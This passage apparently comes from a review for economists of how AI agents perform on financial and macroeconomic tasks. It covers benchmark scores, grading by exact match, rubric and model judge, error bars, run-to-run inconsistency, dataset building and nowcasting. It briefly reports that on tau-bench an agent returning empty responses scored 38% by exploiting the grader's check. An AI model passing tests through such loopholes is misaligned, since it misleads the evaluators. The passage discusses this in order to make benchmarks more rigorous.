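These scores probably understate how often the models would succeed with everyday financial questions, because Wang and colleagues dropped the question types that all five models in an earlier trial answered correctly. In another trial, with 11 models and 86 questions, every model solved the same 41 questions and none solved another 10. The models differed only on the remaining 35, which mostly involved easily confused measures, such as different versions of return on equity, or obscure details of trading.

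The agents rarely failed for lack of searching. They typically ran several searches and compared two or three pages before answering. Their mistakes came from small differences between the figure in the question and the figures on public pages:

- **Different calculation.** For the value of a day's trading in an American share, some agents multiplied the number of shares by the closing price instead of finding the reported value. If a million shares change hands at $100 and another million at a closing price of $110, the true value is $210 million, but this shortcut gives $220 million.
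- **Different day.** For a rarely traded Hong Kong share, agents reported a day on which nobody had traded it, because public pages listed that day as the latest.
- **Unofficial source.** For the yield on two-year Chinese government bonds, some agents gave 1.247% from a website that collects data from elsewhere. The official figure was 1.2439%, which other agents found.

The gap between the two bond yields is 0.0031 percentage points, which is too large to be a rounding difference, since the official yield rounds to 1.244%, but would not affect most economic research. The wrong trading value in the example is 5% too high and could distort a study of market activity. LiveSearch counts both errors simply as failures. An economist would want to know how large an agent's errors tend to be as well as how frequent they are.

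### The same score with different answers

Wang and colleagues also ran three models on the same 85 questions on 14 September and again on 16 September. DeepSeek V4 Pro answered 57 correctly (67.1%) both times, but the verdict changed on 22 questions, 11 from right to wrong and 11 from wrong to right.

| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Correct on 14 September | Became wrong | Became right | Correct on 16 September |
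|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 questions with a new reference answer | 36 | 5 | 11 | 42 |
| 29 questions with the same reference answer | 21 | 6 | 0 | 15 |
| All 85 | 57 | 11 | 11 | 57 |

New reference answers don't explain all of the turnover. Of the 29 questions whose answer was the same on both dates, DeepSeek got six wrong that it had previously got right. Kimi K3 did the same on three and GLM-5.3 on five. All 14 changes were from right to wrong, so a common cause, such as a change in the search results, seems more likely than chance, but one run per date isn't enough to be sure.

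DeepSeek was right about two thirds of the time on each date, but it was right on both dates for only 46 of the 85 questions, or 54%. The overall score does not show this inconsistency, which matters to an economist who updates the same 85 series regularly. A series that was correct on Monday could be wrong on Wednesday, so it would not be safe to check only the agent's first update and trust the rest.

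The turnover also makes small differences between models hard to interpret. Kimi K3's score fell 3.5 points in two days, from 70.6% to 67.1%, which is more than the 3.4 points between first and fifth place in the table of six models.

### Limits of a live benchmark

All 153 questions in the pool are in Chinese, and each has an answer that the program can get with a single data request. They test whether an agent can find one current figure, but not whether it can combine several. Most are about shares and funds, and ten are about the wider economy. An economist should therefore be cautious about applying the scores to English-language research on official statistics.

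The data service is proprietary, so outside researchers can't freely run the programs. They can compare an agent's answers with those saved for a past date, but they depend on Wang and colleagues for new ones. Any mistake in the service's data becomes a mistake in the reference answers. For example, a program that fetched British inflation for April 2025 would return the mistaken figure of 3.5% every day without a warning.

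LiveSearch's questions exclude calendar dates, so they can't test whether an agent can find an old vintage of the data. A question about the growth rate that BEA published on 28 May 2026 would test this, and its answer would never need updating. But a permanent answer can end up in a model's training data, so such a benchmark would need new questions from time to time, which BEA's regular releases would supply.

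## How answers are graded and averaged into a score

Even when the reference answer is correct and current, a benchmark needs a rule for deciding whether an agent's answer matches it. The rule can be a few lines of code, a second language model that acts as judge, or a rubric with points for each step. The same answer can pass under one rule and fail under another. Averaging the results counts every mistake equally and gives a score that is less precise than it looks.

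### Exact match

EconWebArena grades answers by exact match, which can reject correct answers because of their format. Gan and colleagues had reviewers correct the automatic grades on a set of WebArena tasks. They found that the grading program had wrongly failed some runs because of formatting and others because it did not detect a change the agent had made to a site. Depending on the setting, these wrongly failed runs made up 15.5% to 24.6% of the true successes.

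Exact match also accepts some poor answers. Liu and Quan accept the correct number even inside a longer sentence, so an agent asked for British CPIH inflation in March 2025 could apparently reply "2.6% or 3.4%, depending on the index" and pass.

A more serious problem is that an agent can reach a nearly correct number through a flawed analysis. *Evaluating Enterprise Analytics Agents* (2026) describes an agent asked to compare a company's first-quarter revenue with the year before. Its revenue figures were within about 0.3% of the reference answer, but it had used the wrong source table and left out the expected breakdown of the change. Over 30 runs on finance questions, the agent used a wrong table in 15 and left out the breakdown in 27. A grader with a 1% tolerance would have passed the revenue figures, while an exact-match grader would have failed them for the 0.3% difference without detecting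 the larger errors.

*Grading the Grader* (2026) measures a grader's mistakes by its precision (the share of accepted answers that are right) and its recall (the share of right answers it accepts). Suppose an agent answers 60 of 100 questions correctly. A strict grader that accepts 50 answers, all of them right, has a precision of 100% and a recall of 83%. A lenient grader that accepts 66 answers, 59 of them right, has a precision of 89% and a recall of 98%. The agent scores 50% with the strict grader and 66% with the lenient one.

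### Language models as judges

A language model can match answers that are worded differently but mean the same thing. For simple lookups, though, well-written code does almost as well. In *TimeWarp* (2026), a web benchmark, a program that standardised answers before comparing them agreed with a model judge 99.87% of the time. Model judges also cost more than code and can give the same answer different grades.

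They are more useful for marking reasoning. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, gave 38 models 60 graduate problems in microeconomics, each with one verified answer and a worked solution. A judge model, Grok 4.3, marked the final answer, the reasoning and the link between them separately. Akimitsu also tested a version of each problem with an irrelevant passage added. When the prompt asked for an explanation, the results were:

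| Share of responses | Original problems | With an irrelevant passage |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer correct | 62.2% | 49.1% |
| Reasoning matches the worked solution | 57.9% | 45.9% |
| Final answer follows from the reasoning | 85.9% | 84.6% |

On the original problems, at least 4.3% of responses had the right answer without the right reasoning, although some of these may have given no explanation. A grader that checked only the final answer would have passed them all. Adding the irrelevant passage cut accuracy by 13 points but barely affected how well the answers followed from the reasoning. A judge that graded the argument's coherence without a reference answer would have missed most of that drop.

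A second judge model agreed with the first on 97.6% of sampled responses. Agreement this high is harder to reach on open-ended work, where experts themselves differ. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026) covers investment reports, and its human graders needed tens of hours per report, giving developers a strong incentive to use a model instead. They chose GPT-5 after comparing several judge models with eight experts.

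A judge's agreement with human raters depends on who the raters are. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one judge with two panels that had rated the same 1,600 summaries. The judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with those of three experts, but only at 0.03 to 0.07 with those of five crowdworkers. Each panel's combined ratings were reliable, so noise doesn't explain the difference. A benchmark of economic analysis needs a judge that agrees with economists who know the subject.

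### An agent that did nothing and scored 38%

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) provides a checklist for finding faults like these. It separates two requirements. Outcome validity means a pass from the grader shows the agent completed the task. Task validity means an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability the benchmark is supposed to test.

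Their best-known example comes from τ-bench, in which agents handle customer service requests. In 38% of its airline tasks, the customer wants something the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, so the grader checks that the booking database is unchanged. An agent that returned empty responses passed all of these tasks and so scored 38%, higher than a GPT-4o agent's 35%.

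Economic benchmarks could easily have the same problem. If EconWebArena's creators made 20% of its questions unanswerable, to reward agents that recognise when a figure doesn't exist, an agent that always replied "not available" would score 20%. They could report that agent's score as a baseline and give separate results for answerable and unanswerable questions.

Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks and found flaws in outcome validity in seven and in task validity in seven. Some flaws made agents look worse than they were. In the browser section of OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks, changes to live websites had broken 13 of 46 tasks, which lowered one agent's score on the section by 28 percentage points. EconWebArena also uses live websites, but its grader checks a number instead of page elements, so a new layout affects the score only if it stops the agent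 from finding that number.

### FinFIRST: points for sources, facts and calculations

*FinFIRST*, a financial search benchmark from September 2026, grades answers with a rubric. Its 123 expert-written tasks are the 9.78% of candidates that passed review. A second expert solved each question from scratch, and reviewers settled disagreements by rechecking the evidence. They also had several AI models attempt the questions to find ambiguous wording and shortcuts. In three quarters of the tasks, the agent chooses which sources to use, and 61.8% of the tasks require a calculation.

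Each task is worth 100 points, which the experts divided among an average of nearly six criteria. Retrieved facts account for 59.5% of all points, sources for 17.0%, and computation and the final answer for 23.5%. There is no partial credit within a criterion.

For one question, the agent has to calculate Meta's 2025 advertising revenue in the United States and Canada as a percentage of all US social media advertising revenue that year.

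| Criterion | Type | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Identify Meta's official disclosures for 2025 | Source | 10 |
| Identify the advertising industry's revenue report for 2025 | Source | 10 |
| Find Meta's four quarterly figures | Retrieved fact | 30 |
| Find US social media advertising revenue | Retrieved fact | 20 |
| Add up the four quarters | Computation | 10 |
| Calculate the percentage | Computation | 10 |
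| Report it to two decimal places | Computation | 10 |

The reference solution, in billions of dollars, is

18.259 + 20.045 + 21.331 + 25.643 = 85.278

85.278 / 117.70 = 72.45%.

Four hypothetical answers show how the rubric differs from a check of the final number:

| Answer | Number check | Rubric points |
|---|---|---|
| 72.45%, with sources and working | Pass | 100 |
| 72.45%, with working but no sources | Pass | 80 |
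| 72.45% and nothing else | Pass | 10 |
| 72.30%, with sources and working, but the last quarter copied as 25.463 | Fail | 40 |

A sound analysis can still lose points under the rubric. An agent that found an annual total of $85.278 billion and used it directly would lose 30 points for the missing quarterly figures and perhaps 10 more for the missing sum, even though its answer would be the same. *FinFIRST* says its rubrics record valid alternatives, but the one it prints for this question lists none.

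It can also give full marks to a misleading analysis. The numerator includes Canadian revenue but the denominator doesn't, so 72.45% isn't Meta's share of the American market. If Canada brought in 5% of the revenue in the numerator, the US share would be 0.95 × 85.278 / 117.70 = 68.8%. The question defines the ratio clearly, so 72.45% is the right answer. A good research assistant would also warn about the mismatch, but an agent that did so would get no extra credit.

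*FinFIRST*'s developers tested 15 models, once each, with the same tools for searching, opening pages and running code. The table shows five of them.

| | Criteria met | Tasks fully passed | Points for retrieved facts | Points for computation | Correct answers without full evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 87.59% | 69.11% | 88.98% | 82.72% | 9.89% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.45% | 71.54% | 86.85% | 81.58% | 8.70% |
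| Kimi K3 | 84.45% | 59.35% | 84.84% | 77.98% | 21.35% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 75.89% | 44.72% | 81.19% | 72.80% | 34.62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 72.90% | 48.78% | 77.49% | 55.69% | 17.14% |

Claude Opus 5 met 87.59% of the criteria and earned almost exactly the same share of the points, but it fully passed only 69.11% of the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol met fewer criteria but fully passed three more tasks, even though six of its outputs were missing and counted as failures. The share of criteria met is informative for an economist who reviews the agent's work and can finish an incomplete answer, but the share of tasks fully passed is a better guide for someone who wants to use the answers unchecked.

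Every model did worse on computation than on retrieved facts, with gaps from 5.27 points for GPT-5.6 Sol to 21.80 for DeepSeek V4 Flash. Part of the gap comes from how the rubric works, although *FinFIRST* calls computation a bottleneck. In the Meta example, the agent that copied 25.463 did its arithmetic correctly but lost all 30 computation points because every later number was wrong. The computation scores therefore don't show how well the models calculate when their inputs are right.

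Across all 15 models, 1,150 attempts reached a correct answer, and 201 of these (17.48%) lacked a complete chain of evidence. The judge saw only the final response, so an agent may have found evidence that it didn't report. Either way, an economist who needs to cite a source would have to look it up.

The judge was another model, GLM-5.1. In a sample of 50 evaluations, its agreement with finance experts had a Cohen's kappa of 0.816. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, from 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (perfect). If the judge and the experts each passed 80% of criteria, they would agree on 68% by chance, and a kappa of 0.816 would mean they agreed on about 94%. That is high for a single criterion, but a task averages nearly six, and wrongly failing one of them denies the task a full pass. Some of the failed tasks may therefore be the judge's mistakes.

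### How uncertain is 46.9%?

Nine of the ten benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues assessed came without any measure of statistical significance. Liu and Quan don't give one for o4-mini's 46.9% on EconWebArena either, but it is easy to estimate. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger set of possible questions. The standard error describes how much the score would typically vary from one such sample to another. For a success rate *p* on *n* independent tasks, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which for o4-mini gives

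√(0.469 × 0.531 / 360) = 0.026, or 2.6 percentage points.

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, here from about 42% to 52%.

EconWebArena's 360 tasks come in sets of three similar ones, so they aren't independent. If the results within a set have a correlation of *r*, the tasks carry as much information as 360 / (1 + 2*r*) independent ones.

| Correlation within a set | Effective number of tasks | Standard error | 95% interval |
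|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 360 | 2.6 points | 42% to 52% |
| 0.5 | 180 | 3.7 points | 40% to 54% |
| 1 | 120 | 4.6 points | 38% to 56% |

The value of 0.5 is an assumption, and calculating the actual value would require the results for each task. In Miller's examples from other benchmarks, accounting for related questions made the standard error 1.1 to 3 times as large.

The uncertainty matters most when comparing models. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 38.6%, 8.3 points less than o4-mini. Both models attempted the same tasks and probably found many of the same ones hard. Miller recommends comparing models task by task in such cases. With a correlation of 0.5 within sets, the standard error of the difference would be 5.2 points if the two models' results were unrelated, and the lead could be due to chance. If their results also had a correlation of 0.5 with each other, the error would fall to about 3.7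 points, and the lead would be just large enough to be statistically significant. The published averages alone are not enough to determine how correlated the two models' results are.

A score of 69.11% on *FinFIRST*'s 123 tasks has a standard error of 4.2 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Sol leads Claude Opus 5 by three tasks, or 2.4 points, which is almost no evidence that it is the better model.

These calculations account for chance, but not for websites that block an agent or for a faulty grader. EconWebArena's tasks also aren't a random sample of what economists look up, so the interval of 40% to 54% applies at best to similar questions chosen in the same way.

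### One run per task

Suppose agent A always solves the same half of a benchmark's tasks and never solves the rest, while agent B has a 50% chance of solving each task. Both would score about 50% in a single run. But if an economist ran each task five times, A would solve 50% of the tasks in all five runs, and B would solve only about 3% (0.5⁵) in all five. Agent A is much more useful for a monthly update because the economist can learn which series it gets right.

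Real agents fall between these extremes. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran several agents ten times each on 500 programming tasks. An unchanged agent's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. One agent solved 34.4% of tasks in an average run. Given five attempts at each task, it solved 52.9% of them at least once and 15.5% every time.

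An agent's average score can stay steady across runs even when its results on individual tasks change. In *AgentLens* (2026), another test of coding agents, five runs of one agent had an average quality score of 67.28 out of 100 and a standard deviation of 0.94, yet 16 of the 32 test cases passed in some runs and failed in others. Similarly, one model had the same total on LiveSearch's financial questions on two dates but got different questions right. Scores on a single task can vary widely. On an expense reimbursement task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another.

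In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured consistency by running 15 models five times on each task. For a task with success rate *p*, their measure is (2*p* − 1)². It equals 1 if the agent always passes or always fails, 0.36 if it passes four times out of five, and 0.04 if it passes three times. Consistency was low for all the models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. On GAIA, a general benchmark that includes web browsing, accuracy rose over 24 months of releases, but overall reliability barely improved.

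Liu and Quan ran each model only once because they had limited model credits. Repeated runs would have shown which tasks o4-mini solved dependably and made the average more precise. In one of Miller's examples, where questions are independent and their difficulty is evenly spread, running each question four times halves the variance of the score, which reduces the standard error by about 29%. More runs can't remove the uncertainty from having only 120 sets of tasks.

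### Mistakes that cost more than others

A success rate counts every failure equally, whatever its consequences. Rabanser and colleagues borrow an alternative from safety engineering, which defines risk as the probability of a failure multiplied by its severity. The same idea works for economic data if severity is the time a researcher loses to a mistake.

Suppose two agents each look up 100 figures. Suppose also that a missing figure takes five minutes to fill in, while a wrong one takes two hours to fix because someone has to notice it, trace it and redo the analysis.

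| | Correct | Gaps | Wrong | Time lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent C | 85 | 14 | 1 | 14 × 5 + 1 × 120 = 190 minutes |
| Agent D | 92 | 0 | 8 | 8 × 120 = 960 minutes |

Agent D has the higher success rate but takes up five times as much of the researcher's time. It would be the better choice only if a wrong figure wasted less than ten minutes. Some wrong figures also do far more harm than others, because an error such as a growth rate with the wrong sign can reverse a conclusion.

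An average can also hide a rare disaster. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that is safe 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm the other 1% could still have a good average. In their tests on τ-bench, the newest models rarely committed serious violations, but incorrect charges and refunds remained the most common kind of violation.

Mistakes do less harm if an agent can identify its doubtful answers, because the researcher can check those first. Rabanser and colleagues asked agents to rate their confidence after each task. Recent models' average ratings were closer to their actual success rates than those of earlier models. But on GAIA, the ratings were no better at separating right answers from wrong ones, and for some of the newest models they were worse. An agent that is 90% confident in every answer and right 90% of the time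 is well calibrated, but its ratings don't help the researcher find the wrong 10%.

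## Building datasets and estimating current economic conditions

Building datasets and nowcasting are two parts of an economist's work that look a lot like browsing tasks. Building a dataset from public sources can mean looking up hundreds of figures instead of one. Nowcasting, or estimating a current or recent figure before the official one comes out, starts with gathering the latest data and news. Browsing scores are therefore more likely to predict usefulness for these tasks than for other work in economics.

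### Filling a dataset under fixed rules

*Deep Research on a Loop* (Afonso, Galiani and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for building datasets with agents. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether regional governments in 30 countries could borrow money in each of 20 years. Asking a chatbot each of the 600 questions separately would produce 600 memos that the researcher couldn't safely compare, because one might rest on a constitution and the next on an ordinary statute.

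The method therefore sets the rules first. A design agent turns the researcher's aim into a codebook, which defines each variable, the permitted answers and how to get from a source to an answer. It also lists the units to cover, such as each country in each year, and ranks the types of source. Once the rules are set, a second agent works through the units one at a time. For every answer, it must record a word-for-word quotation and its exact place in the source. If it finds nothing, it must log what it searched for instead of leaving a blank. Another agent can later reread the sources and judge whether they support the answers.

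Afonso and colleagues contrast this with EconWebArena, whose tasks concern figures that websites already publish in structured form. Their method is for laws and reports that someone has to read and interpret.

### Tax expenditures in eight countries

They tested the method on a 2025 update of the Global Tax Expenditures Database, which tracks the revenue governments give up through exemptions, deductions and similar tax breaks. The test covered Argentina, Barbados, Bolivia, Brazil, the Dominican Republic, Ecuador, Jamaica, and Trinidad and Tobago.

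The agent answered all 181 questions about laws, institutions and reporting, such as whether a country regularly publishes a tax expenditure report. But it filled only 16 of the 48 cells for revenue forgone as a share of GDP. Afonso and colleagues attribute the gaps to a codebook rule that all of a country's estimates should come from the same report and year where possible. If the latest report gave a figure for value-added tax (VAT) but not for customs duties, the agent recorded a gap instead of using another report. Scored by filled cells, the agent would get 33% on this part, even though it followed its instructions. A looser rule would fill more cells but make the figures harder to compare, and which is better depends on the study.

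Nobody knows how many of the 197 filled cells are right. Afonso and colleagues queued the verification stage but didn't run it, and didn't compare the results with the published database. The figure of 181 out of 181 therefore measures coverage, and an agent that misread every source could have achieved it. The run produced only 136 evidence records for the 197 filled cells, so some records must support several answers, and one misreading could make all of those answers wrong.

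One record shows what a checker would have to decide. Argentina's report gave no peso total for VAT, so the agent added two rows of the same table:

10,632,064.4 + 1,311,227.6 = 11,943,292.0 million pesos, or 1.38% of GDP.

If the first row already included the second, this total would be 12% too high. The agent's note explaining the sum makes the decision easy to find, but someone still has to check it.

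Rereading the cited sources would expose an invented quotation, but it might not reveal that a later law had changed a rule if the agent never opened that law. Catching that omission requires independent research. Three public health researchers independently annotated each test dataset for *The AI Committee* (2025), a system for correcting data that language models collect from the web. The largest dataset contained 125 data points.

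The tax run would have cost about $21 at standard prices, or 11 cents per filled cell. If a person needed five minutes to check each cell, checking would take more than 16 hours. Checking would then account for most of the cost of a dataset that others can trust, so a more accurate agent would save money mainly by reducing the checking needed.

### From single figures to whole tables

The best models answered about 76% of LiveSearch's financial questions correctly. At that accuracy, a table with 400 cells would contain about 96 errors on average (400 × 0.24). If errors are independent, the chance that *k* figures are all correct is the accuracy raised to the power *k*.

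| Accuracy per figure | Expected errors in 400 cells | Chance that 20 figures are all correct | Chance that all 400 are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 76% | 96 | 0.4% | Practically zero |
| 90% | 40 | 12% | Practically zero |
| 99% | 4 | 82% | 2% |
| 99.9% | 0.4 | 98% | 67% |

For someone who needs 20 correct figures, the improvement from 90% to 99% matters far more than the one from 76% to 90%.

Benchmarks that grade whole tables show a similar drop. *WideSearch* (2025) counts a table as a success only if it matches the reference table perfectly, and it scores rows and single cells separately. *Ko-WideSearch* (Jeong 2026) follows the same design, with 228 tables built from Korean sources. One agent scored 92.8 out of 100 for listing the right rows, but only 53.7 for fully correct rows. Across twenty agents, neither more searching nor more spending closed this gap. Dates and names were usually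 right, while open-ended text was wrong most often. This is more encouraging for economists who mainly need numbers than for those who turn the text of laws into data.

### Errors that share a source

In practice, an agent's errors are rarely independent. An agent that picks the wrong series for a country gets every year of that country's data wrong, and one that misreads the unit in a table's heading may misread the whole table. *SODIUM* (2026), which tests agents on turning web data into databases, found that most agents failed to keep rows and columns consistent.

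Suppose the 400 cells are unemployment rates for 25 countries over 16 years. The agent could make 96 scattered errors, or it could use the wrong series for six countries and get everything else right. Its accuracy is 76% in both cases.

| | Scattered errors | Six wrong series |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong figures | 96 | 96 |
| Chance that a given country's 16 figures are all correct | 1% | 76% |
| Errors found by checking one figure per country | About 6 | 6 |
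| Errors left after correcting what those checks reveal | About 90 | 0 |

When six whole series are wrong, 25 checks are enough to repair the table, because finding one wrong figure leads the checker to the other 15 in its series. The same checks barely help when the errors are scattered. An economist could use a breakdown of failures by source, but not a success rate, to judge which situation to expect.

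Clustered errors do more harm when they come from the codebook or the model. If the codebook specifies the wrong measure of unemployment, the figures for all 25 countries will be wrong and none will stand out. Afonso and colleagues note that the individual mistakes of human coders tend to average out across a team, while a model's bias affects every unit. For example, a model that handles English-language sources best could be consistently worse on countries that publish in other languages.

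### What wrong figures do to a regression

Economists usually build datasets to estimate relationships. Suppose that each extra percentage point of unemployment lowers a country's wage growth by 0.5 points, so the true slope is −0.5. If the recorded unemployment rates contain random errors, the estimated slope will tend towards

true slope × signal variance / (signal variance + error variance).

The signal variance measures how much the true rates differ between countries, and the error variance measures how much the recorded rates differ from the true ones. Since the fraction is below one, random errors pull the estimate towards zero. Economists call this attenuation, and collecting more data of the same quality doesn't remove it.

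Say the signal variance is 4, which corresponds to a standard deviation of two points. An agent gets 24% of the rates wrong, each by two points, upwards as often as downwards. The error variance is 0.24 × 2² = 0.96, and the estimated slope is

−0.5 × 4 / (4 + 0.96) = −0.40.

The study would understate the effect of unemployment by a fifth. If each wrong rate were off by only 0.2 points, the error variance would be about 0.01 and the slope would still round to −0.50. The agent's success rate would be 76% in both cases. Random errors in wage growth, the outcome, would make the estimate less precise but wouldn't bias it towards zero.

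The formula assumes that the errors average zero and have nothing to do with the true rates or with whatever else affects wages. Mistakes in units and definitions often break these assumptions:

- **A misplaced decimal point.** In a table of 100 countries, the agent records one rate as 50% instead of 5%. If that country is average in other respects, the variance of the recorded rates jumps from 4 to about 24 and the slope shrinks to −0.08. The table is 99% accurate, yet the estimate is much worse than with 24 errors of two points. Fortunately, anyone who plots the data will notice.
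- **A second definition for some countries.** Now suppose that unemployment has no effect on wages. For half the countries, the agent records a registered unemployment rate that is 2.5 points higher than the international measure, and wages in those countries happen to grow two points more slowly. The regression would show a slope of about −0.22 where the true one is zero. Every recorded figure would look plausible.
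- **Smoothed figures.** Crane and colleagues found that models recalling statistics from memory mix data from earlier and later periods, which flattens the swings. If the recorded swings were exactly half the size of the real ones, the estimated slope would double to −1.0.

### Nowcasting sixteen American indicators

Several central banks publish nowcasts because they can't wait for final data. Testing a language model's nowcasts on past figures is unreliable because the model may have seen the answers in training. In *ChatMacro*, Alam, Boyle and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4 Turbo to nowcast American inflation for 2019 to early 2024 as if it didn't know what came next, and its results were only slightly worse than the Cleveland Fed's. When they asked it every hour from May 2024 to June 2025 about inflation that nobody had yet measured, it fell much further behind. GPT-4 Turbo is now old,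 but the problem with testing on past data remains. The same problem makes it hard to interpret the results of André, Bessec and Goulby (2025), who found that language models nowcast French GDP better than the Banque de France's models in exceptional periods such as the Covid-19 pandemic, and worse in stable ones. They tested for leaked information, but they ran the models after the pandemic.

*Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem with a live benchmark, LiveMacroEval. Four agents with web search estimated 16 indicators, including GDP, consumer prices (CPI), payrolls and home sales. They updated their estimates every hour until each official release, for target months from November 2025 to March 2026. The researchers compared these estimates with nowcasts from five regional Federal Reserve banks, the median forecast of economists surveyed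 by Bloomberg (the consensus) and forecasts from ARIMA, a statistical model that extrapolates each series from its own past.

Combining errors across such different indicators is difficult. Existing home sales accounted for 45% of the total squared error because the numbers are large. Dividing each error by the indicator's typical size shifted the weight to producer prices, whose monthly changes are often close to zero. Zhao and colleagues therefore weight each indicator by how strongly share prices have reacted when its published value differed from the consensus forecast. Under these weights, CPI counts for 33% and existing home sales for 0.06%, so the combined score is more useful to an investor than to a housing economist.

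Their LiveMacro Score is

(*C* − *M*) / (*C* + *M*),

where *C* is the squared error in predicting the market's reaction from the consensus, which implies no reaction at all, and *M* is the squared error when predicting it from the agent's nowcast. Zero means the agent did as well as the consensus. For example, a CPI figure one standard deviation above the consensus has typically lowered share prices by about 0.11%. If an agent predicts such a surprise and shares fall by 0.20%, *C* is 0.20² = 0.0400, *M* is 0.09² = 0.0081 and the score is 0.66. Share prices also move for other reasons, so even a perfect nowcast can lose points.

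A second measure simulates bets on Polymarket, a prediction market where people trade on ranges for each indicator. Every hour, the agent stakes one dollar on the range that contains its nowcast. If the price is 11 cents, a correct bet pays about nine dollars, so the agent earns the most when it is right before other traders.

| | LiveMacro Score, all indicators | Betting return on CPI |
|---|---|---|
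| GPT-5 | +0.004 | −40.2% |
| Bloomberg consensus | 0 | +44.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.028 | +1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.029 | −72.0% |
| ARIMA | −0.118 | – |
| Qwen3-80B | −0.122 | +11.2% |
| Cleveland Fed | – | +91.5% |

GPT-5 tied with the consensus, a strong result because economists rarely beat it. The tie depends a little on the method. When Zhao and colleagues used the median nowcast from the day before each release instead of the last one, GPT-5 fell to −0.017 and Qwen3-235B overtook it. The agents don't seem to have copied the professionals. Their last nowcasts typically differed from the consensus by 0.42 standard deviations of a normal surprise, and GPT-5's large revisions didn't cluster around the Fed banks' updates.

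The betting returns are weaker evidence than one might expect from so many bets. On GDP, three of the four agents beat the Atlanta Fed, but the New York Fed beat all four. GPT-5 placed 1,423 bets in one of the two GDP windows, but every GDP bet depended on the first estimate of growth in the first quarter of 2026. That estimate was 2.0%, the bottom of the winning range of 2.0% to 2.5%, so an estimate of 1.9% would have made every winning bet lose.

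### Finding the news and using it

Zhao and colleagues kept GPT-5 running for five days after three of the releases. Its estimates settled on the published figures within a day. Its estimates of unemployment in March, for example, moved from 4.40–4.45% to the official 4.3%. The researchers conclude that the agent's earlier errors came from forecasting rather than searching. This is plausible for GPT-5, but a published headline number is easier to find than every clue available before its release. The researchers also didn't record what the agents read each hour.

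Qwen3-235B, one of the other agents, does seem to have had a retrieval problem. Its unemployment nowcast stayed at 3.9% for both scored months, while the actual rate was 4.3% to 4.4%. The previous month's rate was public, so a browsing test might well have exposed this weakness.

Estimating inflation for March 2026 also required assessing the latest news. On 8 April, two days before the official figure was released, a government report showed that petrol stocks had fallen more than expected, and the Federal Reserve published minutes that warned of higher inflation. Annual CPI inflation turned out to be 3.3%.

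| | Median nowcast, 2–7 April | Last nowcast | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.50% | 3.30% | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-235B | 3.10% | 3.20% | −0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.65% | 3.42% | +0.12 |
| Qwen3-80B | 2.65% | 2.70% | −0.60 |

All four agents could search the same web, but to use the news about petrol, an agent had to account for petrol's weight in the index. Petrol makes up about 2.9% of CPI and its price rose by 21.2% in March, so it added roughly 0.029 × 21.2 = 0.6 percentage points to that month's inflation. Qwen3-80B's nowcast hardly moved, staying close to core inflation, which excludes food and energy and was 2.6%. Agents also had to apply news to the right month. When oil prices jumped on 4 March, Qwen3-235B raised its nowcast for February, which was already over.

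The agents also shared some mistakes. In March, retail sales rose by 1.7% and industrial production fell by 0.5%, but the four agents' last nowcasts averaged a 0.55% rise for retail sales and a 0.21% rise for production. Both averages were further off than the consensus, so averaging several models didn't replace an independent check.

A sample of GPT-5's written reasoning contains a subtler error. Starting from GDP of $24,066 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and growth of 1.3% at an annual rate, the agent calculated

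24,066 × 1.013 ≈ $24,379 billion

for the second quarter. But this adds a whole year's growth to one quarter. The correct result is 24,066 × 1.013^(1/4) ≈ $24,144 billion. The agent then lowered its forecast to $24,050 billion because of "mixed signals", which implies that the economy had shrunk slightly. Zhao and colleagues print this passage as an example of retrieval, calculation and adjustment without mentioning the error. They report that 93.4% of the calculations they checked were arithmetically correct, but multiplying correctly doesn't help if the growth rate is in the wrong unit.

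Finally, an agent has to decide how far to depart from the consensus. In July and August 2026, Zhao and colleagues compared three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| | LiveMacro Score | Average size of predicted surprise | Right direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | −0.080 | 0.97 | 38% |
| With a financial data plug-in | −0.055 | 0.80 | 31% |
| Team with an independent verifier | +0.020 | 0.26 | 54% |

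The actual surprises averaged 0.62 standard deviations. Let *s* be the size of the market reactions an agent predicts relative to the real ones, and *d* how well the two line up, from −1 to 1. The agent's squared error, as a multiple of the consensus's, is

1 + *s*² − 2*sd*,

which is below 1 only if *s* is less than 2*d*. The team qualified, with *s* = 0.10 and *d* = 0.25. The single agent, with *s* = 0.34 and *d* = −0.08, would have done better by repeating the consensus.

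The plug-in gives structured access to data, though some of its tools need paid subscriptions that the researchers didn't supply. It roughly halved the error on the indicators that move share prices most but increased it on the rest, and overall it made no significant difference. After only a month of releases, the team's lead over the single agent wasn't statistically significant on this score either, but it was significant on a related score that measures the economic surprises themselves instead of the market's reaction. Each run of the team took about 15 minutes. In a sample of runs from late August, the verifier did almost half of the searching, mostly for the same information the first researcher looked for. Zhao and colleagues suggest that reconciling two separate estimates made the team more cautious.

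## Reproducing published studies and choosing among analyses

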